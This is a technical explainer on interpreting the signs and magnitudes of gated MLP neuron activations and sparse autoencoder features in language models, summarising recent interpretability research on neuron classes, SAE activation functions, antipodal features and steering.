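A positive activation can mean that both sums are positive or that both are negative. Two exactly opposite normalised streams can therefore both give a positive activation, because flipping the sign of every entry flips the signs of both g and u and leaves their product unchanged. For example, a gate of 1 and an input of 2 give 1.46, while a gate of −1 and an input of −2 give 0.54. Both are positive, but the first is larger by a factor of eᵍ, here about 2.7.

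The activation's size doesn't reliably separate the two cases either. When the gate is negative (closed), SiLU(g) is never below −0.28, but the input has no such limit. A gate of −1.28 and an input of −20 give an activation of about 5.6, almost the same as in the first row of the table.

If a neuron's gate weights and input weights are identical, g equals u and the activation is σ(g) · g², which is never negative. If they are exact opposites, the activation is never positive. In both cases the weights fix the sign, so it gives no information about the text.

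### Strengthening or removing a direction

The sign also fails to show what the neuron does to the direction it detects. Suppose the input weights have length 1, so that u measures how much of their direction is in the normalised stream. The neuron adds SiLU(g) · u times its output weights. Along the direction of the input weights, this comes to

SiLU(g) · u · (input weights · output weights)

The neuron strengthens what is already there if this number has the same sign as u, and weakens it if the signs are opposite. Because u is a factor in the number, whether the signs match depends only on the sign of SiLU(g) and on whether the output weights point with or against the input weights.

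If a neuron's output weights equal its input weights, then in the first two rows of the table it adds 5.7 to an input of 2 and −5.7 to an input of −2, which strengthens both. In the last two rows it adds −0.54 to an input of 2 and 0.54 to an input of −2, which weakens both. The activations 5.7 and 0.54 are both positive, but the first strengthens the input and the second weakens it. If the output weights pointed the opposite way, all four effects would be reversed.

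Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, classify neurons by comparing their weights in this way. They compute the cosine similarities between a neuron's gate, input and output weights, and count a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5. This gives six classes:

| Class | Cosine of input and output weights | Cosine of gate and output weights, ignoring sign | Typical effect when the gate is open |
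|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | strengthens the one direction that gate and input both read |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | strengthens the input direction if a separate gate direction is present |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | removes the one direction that gate and input both read |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | removes the input direction if a separate gate direction is present |
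| Proportional change | between −0.5 and 0.5 | above 0.5 | adds or subtracts the gate direction, depending on the input |
| Orthogonal output | between −0.5 and 0.5 | below 0.5 | adds a direction that neither gate nor input reads |

The classification ignores the sign of the cosine between the gate and output weights because flipping the signs of both the input and output weights changes it without changing the neuron's behaviour. The third cosine, between the gate and input weights, usually follows from the other two. When it doesn't, Gerstner and Schütze call the neuron an atypical member of its class.

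For example, a conditional enrichment neuron might have input and output weights along a direction for the word "review", and gate weights along a direction for "a verb comes next". When the stream indicates that a verb comes next, the neuron strengthens whatever evidence about "review" the stream already contains. Its activation is positive if that evidence is for the word and negative if it is against it.

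Gerstner and Schütze applied the method to 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In all of them, the median cosine between input and output weights was positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. Conditional enrichment dominated the early-middle layers. The last layers had fewer neurons that write along a direction they read, and those were often proportional change or depletion neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of all neurons fell outside the orthogonal class, rising to about half in layers 7 to 11, and more than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. Of the 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B, about 35% were conditional enrichment neurons, but only about 1,100 were unconditional enrichment or depletion neurons, including atypical ones.

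The share of orthogonal neurons depends heavily on the threshold. Two random vectors with 3,072 coordinates, the width of Llama-3.2-3B's residual stream, typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so a neuron with a cosine of 0.3 counts as orthogonal even though that value is far from chance. Gerstner and Schütze found no cluster of neurons around zero. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) uses only the sign of the alignment between input and output weights, adjusted for the gains of the normalisation layer. By that measure, 53% to 91% of middle-layer neurons in ten gated models are strengthening neurons.

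The layer pattern may not hold for ungated models. Gerstner and Schütze note that earlier work on GPT-2 found depletion neurons mostly in the early layers. They suggest that in gated models, the early-middle layers add related information about a concept, such as "Dublin" when the text mentions Ireland, and the last layers remove information that isn't needed to predict the next token. This remains a hypothesis because they compared weights and did not ablate the neurons.

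### Large activations of either sign

Even if a neuron's positive and negative activations can both have a large effect, they may not respond to related text. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, argue that the two signs respond to different input directions and should be treated as two separate units. The paper compares the original MLPs, keeping only each MLP's largest activations, positive or negative, with transcoders. A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input using a small number of active features.

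Their argument starts from the fact that SiLU(g) is almost equal to g when g is large and positive, so the activation is close to the product g · u. One can write any product as a difference of squares:

g · u = ((g + u)² − (g − u)²) / 4

For a gate of 3, this is (25 − 1)/4 = 6 when the input is 2 and (1 − 25)/4 = −6 when the input is −2. With an open gate, the activation is therefore large and positive when the stream points along the sum of the gate and input weights, and large and negative when it points along the gate weights minus the input weights. The sum and the difference are perpendicular if the two weight vectors have equal length, because their dot product is the difference between the weight vectors' squared lengths. In that case, the stream's component along one direction doesn't constrain its component along the other.

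Shabalin and Piotrowski checked the predicted directions on 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, using only large activations, and found that the average directions roughly matched. They also report that large positive and large negative activations are about equally common, both with an open gate, and illustrate this with one neuron in layer 22. Such a balance is more informative within a single neuron than across many pooled neurons, where it would be weak evidence because each gated neuron's sign convention is arbitrary.

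Some neurons have much larger activations of one sign than the other. Gerstner and Schütze examined six neurons from the last layers of OLMo-7B, chosen because their output weights clearly target a few tokens. In five of them, the largest activation of one sign was more than twice the largest of the other. A neuron that promotes "well", for instance, ranged from −3.66 to 18.63. The cosine similarity between a neuron's gate and input weights probably explains part of this imbalance. When it is positive, g and u tend to share a sign, which favours positive activations. The larger extreme had the expected sign in four of the six neurons. Of the other two, one had a cosine near zero and one had the opposite sign to the one expected.

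The transcoders provide separate evidence that both signs matter. In one large transcoder for a Gemma model, neurons with any matching features had a median of two, typically one for each sign. Since a transcoder feature can't be negative, two features are needed to reproduce both signs of a neuron's activation. Training would have had little reason to produce the second feature if activations of that sign were negligible.

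Shabalin and Piotrowski restrict these claims to large activations. They gave a language model ten examples from each of two units and asked it which unit a held-out piece of text belonged to. Neurons split by sign did about as well as transcoder features when the test used the strongest examples, but noticeably worse when it used examples from the whole range of activations. A description of a neuron's strongest positive examples may therefore be accurate for those examples and wrong for its weaker positive activations.

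### What top positive examples leave out

Researchers often study neurons on dashboards, web pages that show the texts on which a neuron is most active. Listing only the top positive examples is reasonable for ReLU neurons, but for a gated neuron it can leave out all the negative activations. Even a dashboard that shows both extremes can miss smaller activations that are easier to interpret.

In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and recorded how often each of the four combinations of gate and input sign occurred for each neuron. They built a dashboard that shows each neuron's 16 strongest examples of each combination.

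One of their examples is a depletion neuron in the last layer. Its output weights point towards "again", while its gate and input weights both point away from it. In 67.7% of cases the gate was positive and the input negative, so the activation was negative, even though the similarity of the gate and input weights would suggest mostly positive activations. The strongest negative activations, down to −5.12, often came before words such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". The largest positive activations, up to 3.48, had no obvious pattern.

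The clearest examples had a negative gate and a negative input, a combination that occurred 17.34% of the time. In these cases "again" was often the correct or at least a plausible next token, for instance after "once". Their activations never exceeded 1.58, so a list of the top positive examples would have left them out. These examples also show why a neuron's class doesn't determine its effect. The neuron usually removes what it reads, but a slightly negative gate reverses this, so here it raises the logit of "again".

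Gerstner and Schütze (2025) list the same neuron with extreme activations of 5.12 and −3.48, because its input and output weights have the opposite signs from those in the other paper. The neuron's effect on "again" is the same in both papers, but someone reading only the top positive examples would see different texts in each.

### Small negative values add up

Closed gates are common, which is a reason not to dismiss activations with a closed gate as leftovers of a smooth nonlinearity. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that between 62% and 83% of gates are closed at a given token. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe negative gates as uncommon, but they were looking at large activations, where closed gates are rare.

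Each closed gate passes on a small negative multiple of the input, so a strengthening neuron, whose output weights point along its input weights, subtracts a little of what it reads. Most neurons in the middle layers are strengthening neurons, so these small subtractions add up. Dam and Gopalakrishnan estimate that, averaged over directions, a gated MLP cancels 15% to 46% of whatever an earlier layer has added, although it amplifies between a fifth and a third of individual directions.

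This changes how to interpret an earlier finding that, in many models, what one layer adds to the stream points partly against what the previous layer added. Earlier work suggested that the later layer was removing unsuitable content. Dam and Gopalakrishnan compared the later layer's response to the previous layer's contribution at the current token with its response to that layer's contribution at another token. All ten models reduced the other token's contribution by at least as much, although a layer that was removing particular content should have reduced the current token's contribution more.

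They then continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of its SiLU. The average cosine between what neighbouring layers added, measured over part of the network, rose from −0.184 to 0.021, so the cancellation disappeared. The same amount of training with the ordinary SiLU left it at −0.170. Removing the negative part increased the model's loss by 0.165 nats per token, which raises perplexity (e to the power of the average loss per token) by about 18%. But when they trained small models from scratch without the negative part, the loss was indistinguishable from that of ordinary ones, so a new model can apparently learn to do without the small negative values that an already trained model relies on.

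*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports a similar test of the positive side of SiLU, in which suppressing large positive gate values in trained SwiGLU models also worsened their performance.

### Clamping negative pre-activations

In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested whether the negative region contributes to a particular ability. They focused on neurons whose pre-activations have an unusual distribution. For each neuron, they collected pre-activations on Wikipedia text, rescaled them to mean 0 and variance 1, and measured their Wasserstein distance from a standard normal distribution. This is the smallest average distance the values must move to turn one distribution into the other. Neurons with a high distance tend to give very different pre-activations for similar inputs, and in models with GELU or SiLU, their distributions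 are unusual mainly below zero.

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. In each layer, Kong and colleagues took about the top 1% of neurons by this distance and replaced every negative pre-activation with zero, leaving positive ones unchanged:

a′ = max(a, 0)

All three models have gated neurons, and the pre-activation here is the gate. In the four-case table, the clamp sets the last two activations, −0.54 and 0.54, to zero and leaves 5.7 and −5.7 unchanged. The experiment therefore tests negative gates. It removes small activations of both signs but keeps the large negative ones.

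One control clamped the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Another clamped the neurons with the lowest Wasserstein distances, adding more until perplexity rose as much as in the main experiment. Matching the rise in perplexity from clamping 1% of the high-distance neurons required clamping about 20% of all neurons per layer in Qwen, 35% to 40% in Llama and 50% in Mistral. Clamping 2% of the high-distance neurons was enough to double perplexity in Llama and Mistral, while Qwen needed 5%. Clamping random neurons had a much smaller effect.

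Kong and colleagues tested grammar with BLiMP and TSE, two collections of sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ slightly, and only one is grammatical. A model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Clamping the high-distance neurons sharply reduced accuracy, though less in Qwen than in the other two models. Neither control had a comparable effect, even though one had raised perplexity just as much.

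On eight tests of reasoning, knowledge and reading comprehension, clamping the high-distance neurons raised error rates less than the perplexity-matched control did, the reverse of the grammar results. In Llama, the average increase was about 4 percentage points, against about 11 for the control. This makes it unlikely that the grammar results reflect general damage. TruthfulQA was the one exception, with an increase of 5 points against 2 for the control. The extra errors in Llama's next-token predictions, relative to the control, were mostly on determiners, punctuation, auxiliaries and particles, not on nouns or verbs.

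The experiment is good evidence that these models use negative gates when they process grammar. It doesn't show that a negative gate represents a grammatical category, or that grammar requires negative values, since ReLU models such as OPT produce grammatical text without them. Kong and colleagues also emphasise that the neurons separate similar inputs into different negative pre-activations, but SiLU maps some of these to nearly the same value, as it does with −0.5 and −2.5. Whether two such inputs remain distinguishable in later layers depends on the values after the nonlinearity and on the input those values multiply.

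### A procedure for interpreting the sign

The following steps avoid most of these mistakes:

1. Record the gate and the input separately, as well as the activation. For an ungated neuron, record the pre-activation.
2. Collect examples for all four combinations of gate and input sign, and note how often each occurs. Look at the strongest activations on both sides, and at some weaker ones.
3. Multiply the activation by the output weights, and take the dot product with the direction of interest, such as a token's unembedding row.
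4. Describe the effect in terms of that direction, for example "raises the logit of this token", and say what kind of text produces it.

A proportional change neuron in the second-to-last layer of OLMo-7B shows why the last two steps matter. Its most negative activation, −6.14, occurred on the final word of "puts you on multiple webpages at". The gate was positive because the stream did not already point towards "when", and the input was negative because the stream pointed towards words about time. The output weights point away from "when", so multiplying them by −6.14 raises the logit of "when". If the stream points towards neither "when" nor other words about time, the activation is positive, up to 2.67, and the neuron lowers that logit. A suitable description is therefore "promotes 'when' if the model expects a word about time but not yet 'when' itself", even though the activation in that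 case is negative.

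## Reading the sign of a learned feature

In most sparse autoencoders, a feature's value is never negative, so the reader doesn't have to distinguish four cases, as with a gated neuron. A positive value means that the encoder's weighted sum exceeded a threshold. Zero means that it didn't, whether the sum fell just short or was strongly negative. A feature with a positive value can still lower the logit of the token the reader cares about.

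### How SAEs exclude negative values

For each feature, the encoder first computes a score u, the weighted sum plus a bias, which can have either sign. An activation function then sets most scores to zero. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, write the three common functions as follows:

ReLU: max(u − λ, 0)

JumpReLU: u if u ≥ θ, otherwise 0

TopK: max(u, 0) if u is among the k largest scores, otherwise 0

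Here λ and θ are thresholds, and λ = 0 gives the ordinary ReLU. For four features with different scores, the functions return:

| Score | ReLU, λ = 0 | JumpReLU, θ = 2 | TopK, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score furthest from zero is −4, and all three functions discard it. Zhu and colleagues show that this results from a constraint that values can't be negative, not from sparsity. Each function returns the values z that minimise ½(z − u)², where u is the score, summed over the features, plus a penalty for non-zero values, subject to z ≥ 0. The penalty is λz for ReLU and a fixed λ for each non-zero value for JumpReLU. TopK has no penalty but allows at most k non-zero values. For example, if JumpReLU receives a score of 3, keeping it adds a penalty of λ, while setting it to zero adds an error of ½ · 3² = 4.5, so the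 function keeps the score if λ is below 4.5. For a score of −4, the best permitted value is zero, however small λ is. The designer of the SAE chooses the constraint and could drop it and still have a sparse code.

### What a zero means

The example feature from the first section has encoder weights (0.6, 0.8) and an encoder bias of −1. For x = (1, 0.4) its score is −0.08, and for x = (−3, −1) it is −3.6. Both scores give a value of zero, although the first vector points roughly along the encoder weights and the second points away from them. In a TopK SAE, zero can also mean that k other features had higher scores, so the same score can give a positive value on one token and zero on another.

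A zero therefore means "below the threshold in this dictionary". The concept may still be present, and in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) investigated how often this happens. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts on which it was active and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts of the same kind, without giving it a description of the feature. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts on which it is active.

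One study tested an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most features had high sensitivity, meaning that they were active on a large share of new texts meant to resemble their examples. But of 1,347 features that an automated test rated as easy to interpret, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check whether the texts that failed to activate a feature really resembled its examples, human annotators compared 62 of them with those examples, without knowing where each text came from. The annotators rated 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the feature.

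Only about 6% of the interpretable features had a sensitivity of half or less, so a zero from a feature in this group is usually good evidence that the concept is absent. The share may be higher across the whole SAE, because Tian and colleagues left out features that were rare or that were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples, which excluded about four fifths of the sample. They also found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider.

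One known cause of missing activations is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose the directions for "dog" and "labrador" are perpendicular and have length 1, and the model's activation vector on a text about a labrador is their sum. Two features with a value of 1 each can reconstruct this vector, for a total of 2. A single feature that points along the sum needs a value of only √2 ≈ 1.41. Because training penalizes the total of the feature values, it can lower the penalty by adding the dog direction to the "labrador" feature, which leaves the "dog" feature at zero on labradors.

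Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that in an optimal dictionary, no feature is active only when another one is. The proof concerns an idealised SAE without the limits of a real encoder. But when Dorrell tested 3,700 features of an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, using text similar to the training text, no pair broke the conditions for an optimal dictionary. Some pairs did break them on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, a feature for French loan words was rarely active in the English training text but was active across much of French Wikipedia. Readers therefore can't assume that a zero or positive value keeps its meaning when the type of text changes.

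### One axis, two features

Suppose the residual stream has an axis along (0.6, 0.8), and some texts have the value 5 on it while others have −5. A non-negative SAE feature with this decoder direction can reconstruct 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) but not (−3, −4). To reconstruct (−3, −4), the SAE needs a second feature with the decoder direction (−0.6, −0.8), which takes the value 5 on those texts. The first feature is zero both on those texts and on texts that have nothing to do with the axis, so someone who looks only at that feature can't tell them apart.

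Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found many such antipodal pairs among dense features, which they define as features active on more than 10% of tokens. They scored each pair by multiplying the cosine similarity of the two features' encoder weights by that of their decoder directions, and took each feature's highest score over all other features. Antipodal pairs score highly because the product of two negative similarities is positive. If both are −0.95, for example, the score is about 0.90. Near-duplicates would also score highly, but the researchers found none. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens had a highest score above 0.9. The pattern appeared in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and in Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2.

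Sun and colleagues also removed the subspace spanned by the dense features from Gemma's activations and trained a new SAE on the remainder. The new SAE had far fewer dense features, while removing the subspace spanned by the same number of other features did not have this effect. The dense features therefore come from something in the residual stream, although the SAE splits it into two non-negative halves.

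Dorrell works out when a pair of features forms for a single quantity that varies along a line. The SAE can place its bias anywhere on the line, and each feature measures distance from the bias in one direction. With perfect reconstruction, the sum of the feature values is the total distance between the data and the bias, which is smallest when the bias is at the median of the data.

For the data 0, 0, 0, 2, 4, the median is 0 and all other values are above it, so one feature is enough, and its activations add up to 6. For the data 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, the median is 2, so the SAE needs two features with opposite directions. Their activations also add up to 6, whereas those of a single feature counting up from 0 would add up to 10. In general, one feature is enough if the quantity is at its lowest value on more than half of the tokens. This threshold is exact only for one-dimensional data and a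 very small penalty. But it implies that neither feature in a pair is active more than half the time, which, as Dorrell notes, fits the dense features that Sun and colleagues studied.

The derivation also shows what it means for both features of a dense pair to be zero. For example, some dense features in Gemma track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph. If both features of such a pair are zero, then according to the theory the distance is near its median. It can't be absent, because every token has one. As in the section on coordinates, the meaning of zero depends on the origin, but here training determines the origin.

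By the same reasoning, a concept that is absent from most texts but has two opposite sides should also get two features, because its values lie on both sides of the median. However, Sun and colleagues found that the antipodality score rises strongly with how often a feature is active. Most sparse features therefore seem to have no close opposite. They may represent one-sided concepts, such as "this is Arabic script", which are either present or absent.

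### SAEs that allow negative values

Zhu and colleagues propose allowing negative values. Their AbsTopK function keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. With k = 2, it turns the four scores in the table into 3, 0, 0 and −4. To show that one feature can represent both sides of an axis, they wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman". One feature took positive values on "man" and negative values on "woman". This is a single selected feature, so it shows that such features exist but not how common they are.

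In a comparison of AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most levels of sparsity. Six types of test on two layers of each model gave 48 further comparisons. AbsTopK scored best in 40, tied in one and lost to at least one of the others in seven. The losses were spread across several types of test, including finding known concepts with a few features and separating factual attributes.

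Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) got a different result in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK and AbsTopK SAEs on synthetic data, Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2, each time with 4,096 features and k = 40. They trained each SAE several times from different random seeds, matched the features across runs and measured how similar the decoder directions were.

| Data | Error, TopK | Error, AbsTopK | Similarity between runs, TopK | Similarity between runs, AbsTopK |
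|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, independent directions | 0.447 | 0.318 | 0.606 | 0.935 |
| Synthetic, clustered directions | 0.357 | 0.303 | 0.633 | 0.804 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.166 | 0.177 | 0.813 | 0.873 |
| DINOv2 | 0.217 | 0.235 | 0.836 | 0.862 |

AbsTopK gave more stable dictionaries everywhere, but on the two real models its reconstruction error was 7% to 8% higher than TopK's. Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain the conflict with the earlier paper. They normalised the inputs, initialised the encoder as an approximate inverse of the decoder and added a loss term that prevents dead features, which are never active. Zhu and colleagues mention none of these steps, and their training was shorter, so their TopK baseline may have had many dead features. A feature that can be active in either direction is less likely to die, and this alone could explain why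 AbsTopK performed better in their paper. Comparing the number of dead features in the two kinds of SAE would test this.

The synthetic data may also be part of the explanation. Nelson and colleagues generated them from coefficients that were positive and negative equally often, so a dictionary of one-sided features was bound to do badly. If most sparse features in real models are one-sided, AbsTopK has much less to gain there. This would explain why AbsTopK had no advantage in real models, but not why its error was higher. The reconstruction results so far don't show whether models represent most concepts along two-sided axes. Training both kinds of SAE on the same model with both recipes would be more informative than another comparison across models.

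The two papers also report conflicting results on a test that sets features to zero. The test starts with a classifier that relies on a misleading cue, such as gender when it should identify a profession, and measures how well zeroing a few features removes the cue. AbsTopK beat both alternatives in all eight comparisons by Zhu and colleagues, but in Nelson and colleagues' test on Pythia-160M it scored 0.330 against 0.381 for TopK. Nelson and colleagues point out that zeroing may favour TopK, where zero clearly means that a feature is absent. In AbsTopK, a feature can have "man" on one side and "woman" on the other, so zero is a point between the two. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why AbsTopK did so well in the earlier paper.

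### Signs that only labels can fix

Allowing negative values makes the sign of each feature arbitrary, as it is for gated neurons. We can flip the signs of an AbsTopK feature's encoder weights, encoder bias and decoder direction without changing what the feature contributes. The activation's absolute value stays the same, so AbsTopK keeps the feature on the same tokens. Another training run could therefore produce a feature that is positive for "woman" and negative for "man". Nelson and colleagues had to align the signs of matched features before comparing runs.

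Principal component analysis (PCA) has the same ambiguity. The first principal component is the unit vector v that maximises the variance of the scores v · (x − mean) across the data vectors x. Replacing v with −v changes the sign of every score but leaves the variance unchanged. If v = (0.6, 0.8) and a token's vector differs from the mean by (3, 4), the token scores 5 with v and −5 with −v. Software often chooses the sign by a convention unrelated to what the axis represents, such as making the entry of v with the largest absolute value positive. A small change in the data could therefore mirror a plot that had "positive sentiment" on the right.

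A non-negative SAE can represent the same axis without this ambiguity, but it needs a separate feature for each side. In Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues consistently found one antipodal pair of features that reconstructs most of the first principal component. They couldn't readily interpret the pair, so knowing which side of an axis a token is on doesn't necessarily tell us what the axis represents.

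Some probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations, also learn without labels. Contrast-consistent search, for example, looks for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. It takes a question with the answer "yes" and the same question with the answer "no", and trains the probe to give the two versions probabilities p and q that add up to 1 and aren't both near one half. Its loss is

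(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

If p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the loss is 0.01. Flipping the signs of the probe's weights and bias gives p = 0.1 and q = 0.9, and the loss is still 0.01. The loss therefore doesn't distinguish "true" from "false", and it doesn't guarantee that the direction is about truth. A few statements with known answers are enough to choose the sign, but they don't rule out that the probe has found some other property that differs between the two versions.

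Labelled data fixes the sign of a direction. The difference-in-means method averages the activations on texts with a concept and subtracts the average on texts without it, so positive always means "towards the texts with the concept". Zhu and colleagues compared steering with these directions and steering with AbsTopK features on HarmBench, a safety test. The scores were within one point of each other in all four comparisons, and the labelled directions did slightly better in three. A negative score means only "towards the comparison texts", so if those are random web pages, it is not evidence of an opposite concept.

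### From the sign of the value to the sign of the effect

As with neurons, a feature's effect on the output depends on its output direction as well as its value, so a feature whose value is never negative can still be a suppressor.

To find which tokens a feature promotes or suppresses directly, Liu and Deng pass its decoder direction d through the final normalisation layer and multiply the result by the unembedding:

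token scores = U · FinalNorm(d)

Sun and colleagues used a similar projection on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found 114 features that promote or suppress large groups of tokens with the same first letter. For each of these features, at least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens began with that letter.

Liu and Deng apply the same idea to the input by comparing a feature's encoder weights with the token embeddings, which shows what kind of token is likely to activate it. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, where output clusters are almost absent, many features have a clear cluster of input tokens. After the first third of the model, hardly any input clusters remain. A label based on the texts that activate an early feature may therefore be accurate without indicating which logits the feature raises.

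The projection covers only the feature's direct path to the output. It leaves out later layers, whose response to the feature can change with the context. It also normalises the decoder direction by itself, while the model normalises the whole residual stream.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much a feature's effect on the logits varies with context. Using SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they removed the same feature in many contexts where it was active and recorded the change in the logits each time. To avoid confusing the feature's effect with the SAE's reconstruction error, they compared the SAE's reconstructions with and without the feature. A feature with a fixed effect would change the logits in the same direction every time, though perhaps by different amounts. Such features were rare in all three types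 of SAE they tested.

The pattern depended on the feature's function. The features that supported factual recall, such as naming the country a city is in, often had effects with some structure, but these usually spread over several directions. The features that supported operations on the prompt, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a word sequence and copying the word that followed it, had mostly diffuse effects. This makes sense because the word to be copied differs from prompt to prompt, so a feature that helps with copying always has a positive value but has to raise a different logit each time.

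The comparison between the groups is less secure than the overall result. Hoang and colleagues chose thousands of factual features with a method that searches for features needed to change an answer. For each of the prompt-based tasks, they chose only 4 to 78 features, based on how regularly the features were active. Some of the difference between the groups may come from these different selection methods. All the results come from one layer of one model.

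### Why negative steering rarely gives the opposite

It is tempting to assume that if adding a feature's decoder direction makes a model write about cold, subtracting it will make the model write about heat. Suppose the unembedding rows are (1, 0.5) for "cold", (1, −0.5) for "hot" and (0, 0) for "table". The first coordinate is shared by all words about temperature, and the second separates cold from hot. A "cold" feature might write along (1, 0.5). Here is what steering with that direction does to the logits, compared with steering along the difference between the two rows, (0, 1):

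| Steering vector | "cold" | "hot" | "table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × (1, 0.5) | +3.75 | +2.25 | 0 |
| −3 × (1, 0.5) | −3.75 | −2.25 | 0 |
| −3 × (0, 1) | −1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |

Subtracting the feature's direction makes both temperature words less likely and favours "table". Only the difference direction raises "hot". Real features can behave like the first two rows. Liu and Deng list "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust" among the ten tokens that one feature in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B promotes most. Adding a negative multiple of its decoder direction would directly lower the logits of all three, so it would steer the model away from the subject of trust rather than towards distrust.

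Later layers add a second problem because they don't respond symmetrically to positive and negative steering, even when the two changes to the residual stream are equal and opposite. For example, a ReLU neuron that reads the steered direction might have a pre-activation of 0.5. Steering by 2 raises its activation by 2, to 2.5, but steering by −2 lowers it by only 0.5, to zero.

A non-negative SAE feature can only add its decoder direction to the reconstruction, so its training examples describe only one side of the axis. If the feature has an antipodal partner, the partner's examples show what lies on the other side. Without one, adding a large negative multiple of the direction may put the model into a state that no ordinary text produces.

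Sun and colleagues came closest to a direct test by steering Gemma 2 2B in both directions along antipodal pairs. In one text, the two features of a pair in layer 12 seemed to track facts about a casino and the search for a buyer. In another, they tracked healthcare and a press conference. The two features contrasted topics within a text but weren't opposites in the ordinary sense.

For the steering test, they had the model continue a text without steering and then with steering towards each feature. A second language model classified each continuation by which feature's examples it resembled. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the changes in classification went in the intended direction. For the eleven pairs that did best, the second model labelled only 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues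 take this as a sign that these directions track whichever topics are present in the text, though they can't rule out a fixed property that is too abstract to describe. Either way, one would have to know the text to predict what a negative multiple brings up.

The method of intervention also matters. If a feature's value is 3, setting it to zero subtracts 3 times its decoder direction, while clamping it to −2 subtracts 5 times that direction. On a token where the value is already zero, setting it to zero does nothing, but clamping it to −2 still subtracts 2 times the direction. In one test, Zhu and colleagues try to make a model forget dangerous biology by clamping the relevant features to negative values, but only where those features are active. Negative values are sensible here because the goal is to suppress a subject that has no opposite.

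Steering towards an opposite requires specifying that opposite. In the temperature example, this means collecting texts about heat as well as texts about cold, and using the difference between their average activations. One then has to check in the model's output that "hot" became more likely, not just that "cold" became less likely.

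## Comparing the sizes of activations

An activation of 10 can contribute less than an activation of 2. Suppose one SAE feature has an activation of 10 and a decoder direction of length 0.1, while another has an activation of 2 and a decoder direction of length 1. The first adds a vector of length 10 × 0.1 = 1 to the reconstruction, and the second adds a vector of length 2 × 1 = 2. How to adjust two activations so that they can be compared depends on whether they come from different tokens, units or layers.

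| What differs | What the raw values show | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The token | how much more the unit writes on one token than on the other | divide by the length of the stream on each token, if the lengths differ much |
| The unit | nothing by themselves | multiply each value by the length of the unit's output vector, or take the dot product with a direction of interest |
| The layer, for one direction in the stream | how much the stream contains along that direction | divide by the length of the stream in each layer, to compare what the next block receives |

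### One unit on two tokens

Comparing one unit's values on two tokens needs the least correction, because the output weights are the same for both. If the example neuron with output weights (0.5, −1) has an activation of 2 on one token and 4 on another, it adds (1, −2) on the first and (2, −4) on the second. Rescaling the neuron's weights doesn't change the ratio of the two activations, since it multiplies both by the same constant.

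However, the next block reads the stream only after normalisation. If the stream is twice as long on the second token, the two contributions are the same size when the block receives them. This rarely matters much in practice. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured the norm (vector length) of the stream in seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. With 40 prompts per model, the norms varied little, so the tokens differed mostly in direction. The main exceptions are tokens with massive activations, which can make the stream far longer than usual.

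Equal contributions to a logit can change the token's probability by different amounts. With two possible tokens, adding 1 to one token's logit raises its probability from 50% to 73%, but from 99% to only 99.6%.

### Two units on one token

To compare the values of two features, we need to know the lengths of their decoder directions. Bricken and colleagues fixed every length at 1, which makes the values directly comparable. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) explains why some constraint on the lengths is necessary. Training penalises the sum of the feature values, so without a constraint it could lower the penalty by halving every value and doubling the length of every decoder direction, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

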